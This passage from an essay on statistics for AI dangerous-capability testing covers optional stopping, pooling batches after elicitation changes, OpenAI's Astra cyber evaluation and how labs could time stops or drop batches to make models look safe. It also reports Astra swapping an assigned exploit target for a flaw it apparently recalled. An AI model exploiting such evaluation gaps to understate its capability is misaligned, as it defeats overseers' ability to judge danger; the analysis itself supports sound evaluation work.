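In this synthetic test, however, Pilditch had set the safeguard to switch on below 10% instead of the default 1%. The early estimate was 2.7%, so if the trigger depends on the group model's estimate, the default settings could have let the test stop after 120 attempts. That estimate was too high and would have overstated the model's capability, but an evaluator can't rely on errors always going in that direction.

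### Why the intervals cover too little

A separate simulation used ten repeats per task and no early stopping. When the true average was between 10% and 90%, the group model's 94% intervals contained it only about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes this to limited sample sizes and to the indirect way the model estimates the population average.

The interval gives a range for the average success rate on the tasks in the test, but the simulation compared it with the average in the larger population the tasks came from. This difference can explain most of the gap. With the simulation's settings, the choice of tasks adds as much variance as the variation between repeats. An interval that allows only for variation between repeats is therefore too narrow by a factor of √2, so a nominal 94% interval should contain the population average about 82% of the time.

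A lab can therefore use the interval for a claim about these 200 tasks, but it needs a wider one for a claim about cyberattacks or virology in general. *CELEUS* (2026), a method whose intervals remain valid at any stopping time, sets separate error allowances for testing only part of a task pool and for using that pool to represent a population. Repeating the same tasks reduces uncertainty only about those tasks, so an evaluator who wants to generalise should use some of the saved attempts on new tasks.

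The survey *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) warns that reliable early stopping requires a valid sequential rule. optstop's rule leaves the group posterior unchanged, but this does not guarantee that the intervals contain the true value as often as stated. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) aim for that frequentist guarantee by using Pocock's method to adjust the intervals for interim looks. They tested it on records of 206 models that process images and text. Stopping when the 95% interval narrowed to 2.5 points either side of the estimate, the same total width as optstop's default target, saved 80% of the evaluation cost. The experiments differ too much to compare their savings directly, but the result shows that a lab can adjust for interim looks and still stop early.

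### Settings for very rare capabilities

The default prior is a poor match for a task that the evaluator expects the model to fail almost every time, because it gives only about a 0.1% probability that the success rate on a typical task is below 1%. Pilditch suggests centring the prior on earlier results when available. For a new model, an evaluator could use results from similar models, as long as they choose the prior before testing begins.

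The group model also keeps every task's success rate from going below about 0.25%, so that the calculation stays numerically stable, and changing the prior does not remove this limit. The group average can't go below it either, so the software can't support a claim that an AI model's success rate is below 0.1%, however many attempts fail. The limit doesn't conflict with the stopping-rule principle, because it is fixed in advance. It errs on the side of caution, but an evaluator who needs to rule out success rates that low will have to use a different statistical model.

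A test for rare dangerous capabilities should also have a narrower target than five points and a higher trigger for the safeguard, such as the 10% in the synthetic test. The evaluator should require at least one attempt at every task before the group can stop. These changes would save fewer attempts, but missing a success could do far more harm than running a few hundred extra attempts.

### Stopping on precision and stopping on a verdict

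A lab that stops testing as soon as its posterior supports clearing a model may be stopping during a lucky streak that more attempts would have corrected. *Optional stopping in data collection* (2013) argues that researchers should instead stop when the estimate is precise enough, whatever its value.

*Precision and Decisiveness as Goals* (Kazin, 2026) compares these approaches by simulating tosses of a fair coin. A coin counted as practically fair if its chance of heads was between 45% and 55%. Stopping as soon as the 95% credible interval was entirely inside or entirely outside that range led to the wrong conclusion that the coin was unfair about 6% of the time. Stopping when the interval was eight percentage points wide never led to that error, but 62% of the results were inconclusive.

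Kazin recommends requiring both a narrow interval and a clear verdict. This reduced the inconclusive results to 2%, still with no false alarms, and the median test was only 5% longer. A capability test might not do as well, because a model's success rate may be very close to the danger threshold, whereas the fair coin was in the middle of the acceptable range. The combined rule could then use up the whole budget, and the lab would have to report an inconclusive result.

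Stopping at a target precision is also less neutral in capability tests than in Kazin's example. For a coin that lands heads about half the time, the interval's width hardly depends on whether heads or tails is ahead. When the success rate is near zero, the width depends strongly on the number of successes. In the simplified calculation with a five-point target and no safeguard, a model that never succeeds needs 68 attempts, one that succeeds 10% of the time needs about 680, and one that succeeds half the time needs about 1,880. The precision rule therefore stops earliest when a model has no successes, which is also the result that makes it look safest.

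## Extensions that change what is being measured

When a lab extends a test, the stopping-rule principle lets it add the new results to the old posterior only if the old and new attempts share one unknown success rate. Labs extend tests in three main ways:

- **More attempts.** The tasks and the set-up stay the same, so the success rate does too. The lab can add the new counts to the old ones, although having a second chance to clear a model can raise the missed-danger rate.
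- **Better elicitation or a larger compute budget.** A success rate is defined for a stated set-up, so a new set-up brings a new success rate.
- **New tasks.** A model can be good at one set of tasks and poor at another, so the new tasks have their own success rate.

If a lab wants the average success rate over a large pool of tasks and draws tasks from the pool at random, it can add new draws without harming the calculation, because they are more data about the same average. But labs often write new tasks because something is wrong with the old ones, and then the two sets do not come from the same pool.

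### A better set-up after 20 failures

Suppose a model fails all 20 attempts with basic tools. The testers suspect that the tools held it back, so they supply better ones and run 20 more attempts, of which three succeed. With a uniform prior, the lab could publish any of three posteriors:

| Attempts used | Posterior | Mean | Probability that the success rate is 20% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 20 (basic tools) | Beta(1, 21) | 4.5% | 0.9% |
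| All 40 together | Beta(4, 38) | 9.5% | 2.4% |
| Last 20 (better tools) | Beta(4, 18) | 18.2% | 37% |

The pooled estimate of 9.5% describes a model that gets the better tools on half of its attempts. Someone trying to cause harm would use them every time, so 18.2% is the relevant figure. If the lab clears models when the probability in the last column is below 5%, pooling the results would lead it to clear this one by mistake. Pooling also lets a lab lower its estimate by running more attempts with weak elicitation. If this lab had begun with 100 failures instead of 20, the pooled mean would have been 3.3%.

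The lab should keep the two batches apart because the testers changed the tools. The lack of a clear difference between the batches doesn't justify pooling them. These scores are only 1.2 times as probable if the two set-ups share one success rate as they are if the rates are unrelated, so they provide almost no evidence about whether the tools helped.

### A model that links the two rates

Discarding the first batch of trials wastes evidence, because a model that fails 20 times with basic tools is less likely to excel with better ones. A lab can use both batches if it states how the two success rates are related.

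Let θ be the success rate with the better tools and κθ the rate with the basic ones, where κ is a fraction between 0 and 1. The likelihood of the two batches is then

(1 − κθ)²⁰ × θ³(1 − θ)¹⁷.

If κ is 1, the tools make no difference and the formula reduces to the pooled one. If κ is 0, the model could never have succeeded with the basic tools, so the first 20 failures carry no information about θ.

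A lab that has no idea how much the tools matter might give κ a uniform prior. Averaging over κ then gives θ a posterior mean of 15.1% and a 23% probability of being 20% or more. If tests of earlier models suggest that the basic tools achieve at least half the success rate of the better ones, the lab might instead use a uniform prior between ½ and 1, which lowers the posterior mean to 11.4%.

Most of the difference between 9.5% and 18.2% therefore comes from the lab's prior for κ. The lab should choose that prior before it sees the second batch, for the same reason that it should fix its prior for θ. AISI's optstop package avoids the problem by keeping set-ups in separate groups, which AISI describes as combinations of a model and the settings that affect performance, such as the token budget.

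### Larger compute budgets

Evaluators typically report an agent's score at one fixed level of spending, as METR (2026) notes. An AISI study by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much that practice can hide. In the main experiment, six models attempted tasks from five benchmarks with far more tokens than usual. The models could also submit answers repeatedly, and when their context filled up, a summary replaced the older material. The average gains over the usual budgets varied widely:

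| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (software) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

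The first two averages are rough because the spread of gains across models was almost as large as the average, and the FrontierMath set had only 12 tasks. The gains on the software benchmarks are small partly because the usual budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a rise of about 25% on software tasks when the budget grows from only 1 million tokens to 10 million.

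The scoring was also generous, counting an attempt as a success if any of up to 999 submissions was correct, even when the model had no way of knowing which one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, scores on most benchmarks fell. For a capability test, the generous rule makes sense if a user could recognise the right answer, as an attacker can when an exploit works, but it makes less sense for medical advice.

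In dangerous-capability testing, larger budgets matter most for cybersecurity. McFadyen and colleagues also analysed ten models on 71 of AISI's hacking tasks, and all ten were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI warns that its samples are too small for precise success rates, but an average run at the higher limit cost only about $10, so 20 runs would cost about $200.

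AISI estimates that the best models have an 80% success rate on tasks that would take a skilled human roughly two hours when given 2.5 million tokens, and on 14-hour tasks when given 50 million. The longest tasks need the most tokens, so a fixed budget cuts them off first.

The linked model suits this kind of extension well. If the 20 failures came from attempts limited to 10 million tokens and the second batch allowed 50 million, κ is the share of successes that would occur within the first 10 million. Records of earlier models can provide a prior for κ. But McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually score higher at large budgets, where they begin to solve harder tasks. If a new model depends more on the extra tokens than earlier models did, a prior based on those models will make κ too high and the estimated success rate too low.

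### Picking the best of several set-ups

Testers who are improving elicitation usually try more than one change. Suppose a lab tries five prompts, runs 20 attempts with each, and reports the highest score. If the true success rate is 5% with every prompt, the highest score will average 11% by chance.

A Bayesian calculation does not automatically correct for this luck. If the five success rates were unrelated and came from the lab's prior, the posterior for the winning prompt would be right despite the selection, because the other batches would contain no information about that prompt's rate. But prompts for the same model usually have similar success rates, so four mediocre batches are evidence that the fifth was lucky. The lab therefore needs a model that links all five rates and includes every batch.

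A simpler remedy is to run new attempts with the winning prompt and base the estimate on those alone. In this example, they would average 5%. If the testers tailored the prompt to particular tasks, they also need new tasks. In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) separates a development set, on which evaluators improve the set-up, from a test set, and tells evaluators to watch for overfitting. AISI has a similar checklist for elicitation experiments, which includes using a proper baseline, running a pilot study and avoiding data leakage.

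Picking the highest score at least errs on the side of caution for the set-ups the lab tried, but picking the lowest is dangerous. If the true rate is 10% with each of the five prompts and the lab runs 20 trials per prompt, there is a 48% chance that at least one prompt produces no successes. The lab could then decide that this prompt was the most realistic and report 20 straight failures.

Even an accurately reported maximum is not an upper limit on what the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can establish only lower bounds, because nobody can tell whether elicitation is optimal. Their example is GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of a set of software flaws in its first evaluation and 71% after other researchers built better tools around it. A posterior from the first evaluation could have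 been correct for that set-up and still have been of little use to a regulator assessing the danger.

This limitation matters less when a lab only needs to rule out what particular people could achieve. Barnett and Thiergart accept that, in principle, evaluators could assess misuse if they were better than potential attackers at bringing out a model's capabilities, but doubt that current evaluations meet that standard.

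### OpenAI's evaluation of Astra

OpenAI's tests of its model Astra in August 2026 combined several kinds of extension. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, a conclusion it had reached the previous night. A model meets this threshold if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI based its conclusion on preliminary results and expert assessments, and said that testing would continue.

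One of the benchmarks was ExploitBench, which asks a model to exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the flaws in its training data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an attempt in which Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different one and exploited that one instead.

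OpenAI therefore built a new benchmark from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August, after the end of Astra's training data. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 39.0% on this set. Averaging the two scores over all 61 flaws would give 80%, which describes neither benchmark. The old benchmark combines five attempts at each flaw and gives credit for partial progress, while the new score counts only full control over the code that runs. Because the scoring differs, the drop from 100% to 39% does not measure how much Astra had memorised. Some of the new flaws may not permit full control, so 100% may be out of reach.

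The new benchmark also shows how a limit can affect a score. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 5.5% with at most 300 turns and 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. Astra's score is about seven times the first figure but only 3.4 times the second.

OpenAI says its published scores are "the maximum at any effort", the best result across settings for how long the model reasons. It also reports the share of tasks that a model solves within several attempts. On SRE-Bench, a set of reverse-engineering tasks, Sol solved 55.9% in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If Sol had a 55.9% chance of solving each task, four independent attempts would have solved 96%. The much smaller rise suggests that Sol solves some tasks reliably and others almost never, so neither percentage applies to a typical task.

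Experts then tested Astra on real software, supervising it for safety but giving it no ideas. After 29 hours, Astra broke out of a browser's protections, but the experts found that the build lacked some of the defences in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. The second stage was a different task, and Astra started it with a working exploit from the first, so an analyst could not treat the two successes as independent trials with the same success rate.

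On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release two days later, repeated this verdict. Both documents give a category, but not the posterior probability that Astra meets the threshold or the minimum probability OpenAI would require to declare that it does.

Readers can calculate posteriors for some of the parts. Astra solved 10 of 22 challenges in Sandbox Bench, an internal test of software flaws. If those challenges were a random sample from a pool, a uniform prior would give a mean success rate of 46% for the pool, with a 95% credible interval from about 27% to 65%. But no formula converts that interval into a probability that the model can attack "many hardened real-world critical systems".

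Changing the tests did little to weaken the verdict that the capability is present, because a working exploit against the official release of a browser proves that the model can produce one, however many tools or tests OpenAI tried first. Generalizing from a few targets to many is uncertain. In tests by Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, but it did not successfully attack any fully hardened target. OpenAI had to weigh that result against its own experts' findings.

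The choice of set-up would have mattered far more if OpenAI had concluded that the capability was absent. OpenAI calls its results a lower bound because longer runs or better tools might reveal more capability.

### Testing again after a fix

Engineers testing safety-critical software faced a similar question long before AI labs did. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe an emergency shutdown system for a nuclear reactor. Its owner wanted to show with 99% confidence that the system would fail on fewer than one in 1,000 demands (situations that require a shutdown). With a uniform prior, that takes 4,602 simulated demands in a row without a failure.

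If the software fails during the test, engineers must remove the fault. Some people had proposed treating the repaired software as a new system and repeating the original test. This is less strict than it seems, because it ignores the failure as well as the demands that the software handled before it failed. If the owner may restart the test as often as necessary, even unacceptable software will eventually pass.

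Littlewood and Wright instead keep the whole record and assume that the repair made no difference to the failure probability. After one failure, the total needed is 6,635 demands. The length of the second test therefore depends on when the failure occurred:

| Demand on which the software failed | Further demands needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6,634 |
| 1,000 | 5,635 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 |
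| 4,602 | 2,033 |

Starting again with 4,602 demands is therefore too lenient if the first failure came before demand 2,033, and stricter than the calculation requires if it came later.

They prefer a requirement based on future performance, such as a 99% probability of no failure in the next 46 demands. This also takes 4,602 demands if none fail, but one failure raises the total to 9,229. Even if the failure comes on the last planned demand, the extension is longer than the original test. Two standards that require the same number of demands when there are no failures can therefore require very different totals after one failure.

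The method assumes that the repair left the failure probability unchanged. Littlewood and Wright consider this pessimistic in one way, since removing a fault should lower that probability, and optimistic in another, since a bad repair could introduce a worse fault. They do not model that second possibility.

An AI lab faces the same problem if a model succeeds at a dangerous task and the lab retrains it to remove the capability before resuming the test. Keeping the earlier success in the count is cautious, as long as the retraining did not make the model more capable. Better elicitation, however, is meant to raise the success rate, so pooling the results from before and after the change makes the model look safer than it is, as in the example of 0 and then 3 successes.

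Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) show in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* that using the old system's distribution as the prior for its replacement can give estimates that are too optimistic, even when the replacement is certain to be better.

For example, suppose the old version of a model was equally likely to have a harmful-output rate of 10% or 0.1% per attempt. Retraining reduces the higher rate to 3% and leaves the lower one alone, so the new version is no worse in either case. After 30 clean attempts with the new version, a lab that still uses the old distribution almost rules out the higher rate and calculates an expected harm rate of 0.5%. The correct figure is 0.9%, because 30 clean attempts are much weaker evidence against a 3% rate than against a 10% rate.

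### Whether any set-up stays the same

One might object that every extension changes something. The second batch runs on a different day, perhaps on other servers, and the testers have learned from the first, so the principle would never apply if it required identical conditions.

The principle holds even if conditions vary between attempts, as long as the testers have no reason to expect later attempts to go better or worse than earlier ones, so that the order of the results carries no information. The success rate is an average over whatever the stated set-up leaves to chance, such as which server handles an attempt. The objection also applies to tests with a fixed sample size, because a lab that plans 40 attempts from the start may run the last 20 on another day. Changing conditions are a problem for the assumption of a single success rate whether or not anyone looks at the results halfway.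 But drift does more harm when the results determine when the lab stops, as Gelman warned.

A small drift in a model's success rate matters little when the test has few attempts. If the rate moves from 10% in the first 20 attempts to 11% in the next 20, pooling the data gives an estimate of the average rate, 10.5%, which is half a point from either one. That difference is negligible when the credible interval is 20 points wide, but with thousands of attempts the interval would be narrow enough for it to matter.

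A lab that doubts whether its set-up stayed the same can include that doubt in the calculation. The lab that saw two successes in 20 attempts and then three in 20 more with the same set-up had a posterior mean of 14.3%. If it had allowed a 10% chance that some unnoticed change made the two success rates unrelated, the scores would have reduced that chance to 3%, because they are 3.5 times as probable if the rate stayed the same. The estimate for the second batch would have risen only to 14.4%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) takes a more general approach for software that has not failed in testing, deriving conservative bounds on the failure probability that allow for an assessor's doubts about whether the tests were independent and alike.

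Testers should treat deliberate changes differently from background variation, because new tools, a higher token limit, a different grader or a repaired bug all give them a reason to expect different results. If a bug affected only some attempts, the lab can rerun those and keep the rest, but it must look for the bug among successes as well as failures. In its guidelines, METR asks evaluators to explain every run they count as a failure. If testers excuse and rerun only failures, they give the model extra chances and raise its score, although overestimating is at least the safer error in a test for dangerous capabilities.

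Before the second batch begins, the lab should write down what has changed and whether it will pool the results, link them or keep them separate. If it waits until the scores are in, it can choose whichever treatment gives the answer it wants. With 0 successes in 20 attempts followed by 3 in 20, pooling gives an estimate of 9.5%, while keeping the batches separate gives 18.2% for the second.

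## What an outside reader needs when the lab decides when to stop

A lab that stops for uninformative reasons and keeps its set-up constant can calculate a posterior that is correct for its own purposes. An outsider, such as a regulator, may start from a different prior and sees only what the lab publishes. The outsider also knows that the lab usually benefits from a verdict of "safe".

### One record, two posteriors

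Suppose again that dangerous models succeed on 10% of attempts and safe ones on 1%. A lab thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is dangerous, and will clear it once that probability falls to 5% or less. Eight failures in a row lower the odds of danger from 0.111 to 0.052, which is a probability of 4.9%, so the lab stops and clears the model.

A regulator who started with a 40% probability of danger sees the same eight failures. Its odds fall from 0.667 to 0.311, which is a probability of 23.7%. If the regulator is right about how common dangerous models are, 400 of every 1,000 models are dangerous. Of those, 172 would fail eight times in a row, as would 554 of the 600 safe models, so nearly a quarter of the models that passed the test by failing eight times would be dangerous.

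| Prior probability of danger | After eight failures in a row | Failures in a row needed to reach 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.9% | 8 |
| 20% | 10.4% | 17 |
| 40% | 23.7% | 27 |
| 60% | 41.2% | 36 |

The regulator would also be at 23.7% if the lab had fixed eight attempts in advance, so the stopping rule did not cause this disagreement. But the lab's prior determined when it stopped. A more optimistic lab stops after collecting less evidence, so it has less to show anyone who doesn't share its optimism.

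The 4.9% figure is of little use to the regulator by itself. A lab that started at 40% and saw 27 failures in a row would report 4.8%, almost the same number from more than three times as much testing. If the lab also publishes its prior, the regulator can divide the posterior odds by the prior odds to get the likelihood ratio, about 0.47, and apply that ratio to its own prior.

The regulator can use the lab's ratio only if it accepts the lab's two hypotheses. If it instead thinks that dangerous models succeed on just 3% of attempts, eight failures are 0.85 times as probable for a dangerous model as for a safe one, and its probability of danger falls only from 40% to 36%. The regulator can calculate this from the raw counts (no successes in eight attempts) but not from the lab's ratio. If the test has several tasks, the regulator needs the counts for each one, because the success rate may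 differ between them.

The regulator should also ask where the lab's 10% came from. Moving from 40% to 10% takes about 19 failures in a row, so the lab started as if it had already seen them. If the 10% came from testing an earlier snapshot of the model, the lab can publish those results, and the regulator may come to share some of its confidence. If the 10% is only an opinion, the regulator has no reason to adopt it.

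### Results left out of the record

Suppose a lab runs 20 attempts and the model succeeds twice. The lab then calls this batch a pilot, runs 20 more attempts with the same set-up, sees no successes and publishes only the second batch. With a uniform prior, the posterior mean success rate is 7.1% for all 40 attempts but 4.5% for the second batch alone.

The omission distorts the estimate more in the example with two kinds of model. A regulator with a 40% prior would put the probability of danger at 64% given the full record, but at only 9% given the published half.

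The stopping-rule principle assumes a complete record, so it doesn't justify ignoring how the lab chose what to publish. If that choice depends on results the reader can't see, its probability depends on the success rate and doesn't cancel out of the Bayesian estimate.

For example, suppose a lab is willing to run up to five batches of 20 and publishes the first batch that has no successes. A dangerous model has a 12% chance of having no successes in a given batch, but a 48% chance of producing at least one such batch in five. A safe model is almost certain to produce at least one. The published batch is therefore about 0.48 times as probable for a dangerous model as for a safe one, compared with 0.15 if the lab had run only one batch. The regulator should put the probability that the model is dangerous at 24% instead of 9%.

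To make that correction, the regulator has to know how many batches the lab was prepared to run, so the lab's intentions matter again when part of the record is missing.

A lab may have a good reason to exclude a batch, such as a broken grader or the wrong version of the model. It can still publish the batch along with the reason, so that readers who disagree can add those attempts back.

### What a lab can gain by choosing when to stop

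Economists have studied how much a self-interested tester can achieve even if it hides nothing. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, use the example of a prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report the full outcome. After a perfect investigation, the judge would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that incriminates all the guilty and three-sevenths of the innocent. Anyone it incriminates is as likely to be guilty as innocent, so the judge convicts all of them, which is 60% of defendants.

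The judge in this example makes no mistake and knows what the prosecutor is doing. The prosecutor cannot change the judge's average belief. The judge's probability of guilt ends at 50% for 60% of defendants and at zero for the rest, which averages 30%, the figure the judge started with. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only limit, because for any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior, there is an investigation that produces it.

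Their prosecutor designs the whole investigation in advance. A tester can get much the same result just by deciding when to stop, as Brocas and Carrillo (2005) show in *A Theory of Influence*, the working version of an article published two years later as *Influence through ignorance*. In their model, a "leader" collects free evidence one piece at a time, and a decision-maker sees each piece as it arrives. If the probability that both assign to some claim starts at p, and the leader stops when it reaches either a high value H or a low value L, the chance of reaching H first is

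(p − L) ÷ (H − L).

The regulator with the 40% prior clears a model once the probability of danger falls to 5%, so the probability that the model is safe must rise from 0.60 to 0.95. If a lab cares only about clearance and can run tests for free, it loses nothing by continuing to test a blocked model. It therefore gives up only when danger is practically certain, which makes L zero. Its chance of clearance is 0.60/0.95, or 63.2%.

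Testing that revealed the truth every time would clear 60% of models. The other 3.2% are dangerous models that had a lucky run, and they make up 7.9% of all dangerous models. That is exactly the ceiling on missed danger for this prior and threshold. A lab that times its stops as selfishly as possible can reach the ceiling but cannot break through it. (The formula assumes that evidence arrives in very small steps. With whole attempts the lab falls slightly short.)

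An extra 3.2% can cancel everything the regulator gains from testing. At a 5% threshold, as before, each dangerous model cleared counts as much as 19 safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, the lab gets 600 safe ones and about 32 dangerous ones cleared, so the harm from the dangerous models equals the benefit from the safe ones. The regulator would have done equally well by blocking every model untested. The judge is in the same position, reaching the right verdict in 70% of cases either with the prosecutor's investigation or by acquitting everyone.

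Brocas and Carrillo also point out that the decision-maker can infer nothing from the leader's decision to stop, because both sides see the same evidence. This is an economic example of uninformative stopping, so the regulator can leave its posterior unchanged, but it may need a different rule for acting on that posterior.

A regulator could avoid setting a sharp threshold. According to Brocas and Carrillo, the party that decides when to stop gathering evidence gains nothing from the timing if the decision-maker's response changes in direct proportion to their belief. A regulator could approximate this by requiring safeguards that become steadily stricter as the probability of danger rises.

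The regulator could also commission its own testing. Suppose a study that would settle the question costs a fifth of the benefit of clearing one safe model. At a 5% probability of danger, the regulator would rather pay for the study than rely on the lab. It would accept the lab's evidence only once the probability had fallen to about 1%, so a lab that wanted to avoid the study would have to keep testing until then. Brocas and Carrillo find the same pattern in their model. The decision-maker never buys the extra information, but the leader provides more because the decision-maker could buy it. According to a USC news release about the published article, competing sources of information also weaken the leader's influence and can remove it.

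The disagreement about priors also changes the lab's incentives. The lab in the first example thinks 90% of models like its own are safe. If it tested until the regulator was satisfied or the danger was clear, it would expect clearance about 91% of the time, while the regulator would expect 63%. An optimistic lab therefore has a reason to keep testing after it has convinced itself that its model is safe. More generally, *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) gives conditions under which controlling an experiment benefits the side that controls it for almost every pair of differing priors, even where it would bring no benefit if the two sides agreed.

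### Setting the standard before testing starts

In *Research and the Approval Process*, Henry and Ottaviani (2019) account for the cost of research and the losses from delay, and compare three ways of dividing power between a company and an evaluator. They draw on the history of American drug regulation.

At first, companies decided when to present their evidence, and doctors and patients could only accept or reject it. In the model, a company that controls the timing stops as soon as it has just enough evidence for the evaluator to approve.

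In 1938, after a drug containing a toxic solvent had killed about 106 people, Congress strengthened the FDA, which gradually gained the power to demand more data. An evaluator with that power insists on stronger evidence. But because the company pays for the research, the stricter standard also leads the company to abandon unpromising products sooner.

Reforms in 1962 brought the third arrangement, in which the evaluator commits to a standard before research begins. The evaluator does best with a standard stricter than the minimum at which it would be willing to approve, but more lenient than the one it would hold out for without a commitment, because the company keeps testing when the standard is within reach. Henry and Ottaviani show that both the company and the evaluator do better this way than when the evaluator can keep asking for more evidence.

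In the capability example, the regulator could commit to a threshold of 1% instead of 5%. A model that never succeeds would then need 44 attempts to pass instead of 27. If the lab still tested every model to the end, at most 1.5% of the dangerous ones would pass, or about six in every 1,000 models. The harm would be about 115, against a benefit of 600. But if attempts are expensive, the lab may give up on a safe model after one unlucky success, which would reduce that benefit.

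Henry and Ottaviani find that society can be better off leaving the company in charge when costs are high enough. Their measure of social benefit adds the company's profit to the evaluator's payoff. Most of the harm from dangerous capabilities would fall on other people, so the comparison is useful only if the evaluator's payoff includes that harm.

### When the lab can also hide results

The regulator in these models sees every result. Brocas and Carrillo consider a leader who collects evidence privately and then decides what to show. If the decision-maker can verify whatever the leader shows, the leader gains nothing by hiding evidence, because the decision-maker assumes the worst about anything withheld. Brocas and Carrillo take this argument from Paul Milgrom and John Roberts. A lab with two successes in its first batch would then prefer to publish them, because the regulator would otherwise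 assume there were ten.

This reasoning works only if the regulator knows that something is missing. Henry and Ottaviani note that private but verifiable results lead to the same outcome as public ones only if the evaluator can observe how long the research lasted. If the regulator knows that the lab ran 40 attempts, a report on 20 of them will make it suspicious, but if it doesn't know the total, the 20 will look like a complete test.

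Real readers may also be less sceptical than the theory requires. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports a laboratory experiment in which participants playing researchers could manipulate the choice of sample to win approval. They did so largely as theory predicted and benefited from it, while the participants playing evaluators departed significantly from the predictions. Telling readers about omitted results is safer than relying on them to guess.

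### What published reports disclose

The most detailed reporting standard for these tests is STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from government, AI companies and elsewhere. It has 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities, but none covers when or why testing stopped, or whether anyone looked at the results during testing.

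Several criteria ask for related information. For full credit, a developer has to state whether it set its score thresholds before or after the test, and whether it registered in advance what would have changed its conclusion. It must also report how many questions the model attempted, how many are in the full test and how it chose the subset. These counts would show, for example, whether early-stopping software had skipped some tasks.

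Another criterion is that a report should give a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs, but only the runs "included for the statistics reported". A lab that dropped its first batch could meet this criterion by stating that its figures come from one run of 20 attempts. Under STREAM, a report should also give results under alternative testing conditions, or state that there were none, but a dropped batch with the same set-up is not an alternative condition.

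One of STREAM's example answers describes a test that is extended when early results are poor. The fictional lab generates up to three more responses to any question on which the model first scores poorly. If the lab counts the best response to each question, a model with a 10% chance of success on each response would succeed on about 34% of the questions. This is a sensible way to look for dangerous capabilities, and readers can interpret the score because the lab describes the procedure.

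Actual reports have disclosed much less. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares STREAM with three reports from the spring of 2025, before the standard existed: those for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report fully or partly met 16 of the 23 criteria listed, and none met the other seven. No report specified concretely what evidence would have reversed its conclusions. All three included a version of the same virology test, but only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals for it. Reed and colleagues thought reporting was improving over time, and three reports from one spring are weak evidence about current practice.

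Zach Stein-Perlman similarly complained in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) that the companies rarely explained why their results indicated safety or what results would change their minds. He also gives examples of how much scores depend on the rule for counting attempts. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, then recalculated it with several attempts per task and got about 0.72. Anthropic once planned to give its models ten tries at each such task and count the task as passed if any try succeeded, but later gave them only one. A model that succeeds on 10% of its attempts at each task would pass 65% of the tasks with ten tries and 10% with one. A reader who has the result of every attempt can apply either rule.

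Outside evaluators can check some of this, but they often get little information and only days to work, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). AISI and another evaluator, Apollo, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access, which covers time as well as information, but Charnock and colleagues say it does not specify what this means in practice. They want evaluators to have lasting access to the same version of a model, partly so that developers cannot pick their best runs.

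If a developer cuts an evaluator's access short because of a result in its own unpublished tests, the stop is informative, and the evaluator may not know that it is.

STREAM's appendix recommends several medical guidelines to developers who run uplift studies, including CONSORT, the long-established standard for reporting randomised trials. Researchers who follow CONSORT explain any interim analyses and stopping guidelines, and state why the trial ended or was stopped. An AI developer could report the same information about a benchmark test in a few lines.

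### What a lab should publish

The ways in which a correct posterior can mislead an outsider suggest what a lab's report should contain:

| Information | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Successes and failures for every attempt, by task and in order, including excluded batches | Readers with other priors cannot calculate their own posteriors, and a dropped batch goes unnoticed. |
| The prior, the reasons for it and the date the lab fixed it | Readers cannot separate the lab's optimism from its evidence, or tell whether the lab changed the prior after a look. |
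| The planned number of attempts, the interim looks and the rule for clearing a model | Nobody can calculate how often the plan would clear a dangerous model. |
| Who stopped or extended the test, why, and what they had seen besides the scores | An alarm that should raise the probability of danger stays out of the estimate. |
| Any change to the model, tools, tasks, limits or grading between batches | Readers pool attempts that do not share a success rate. |
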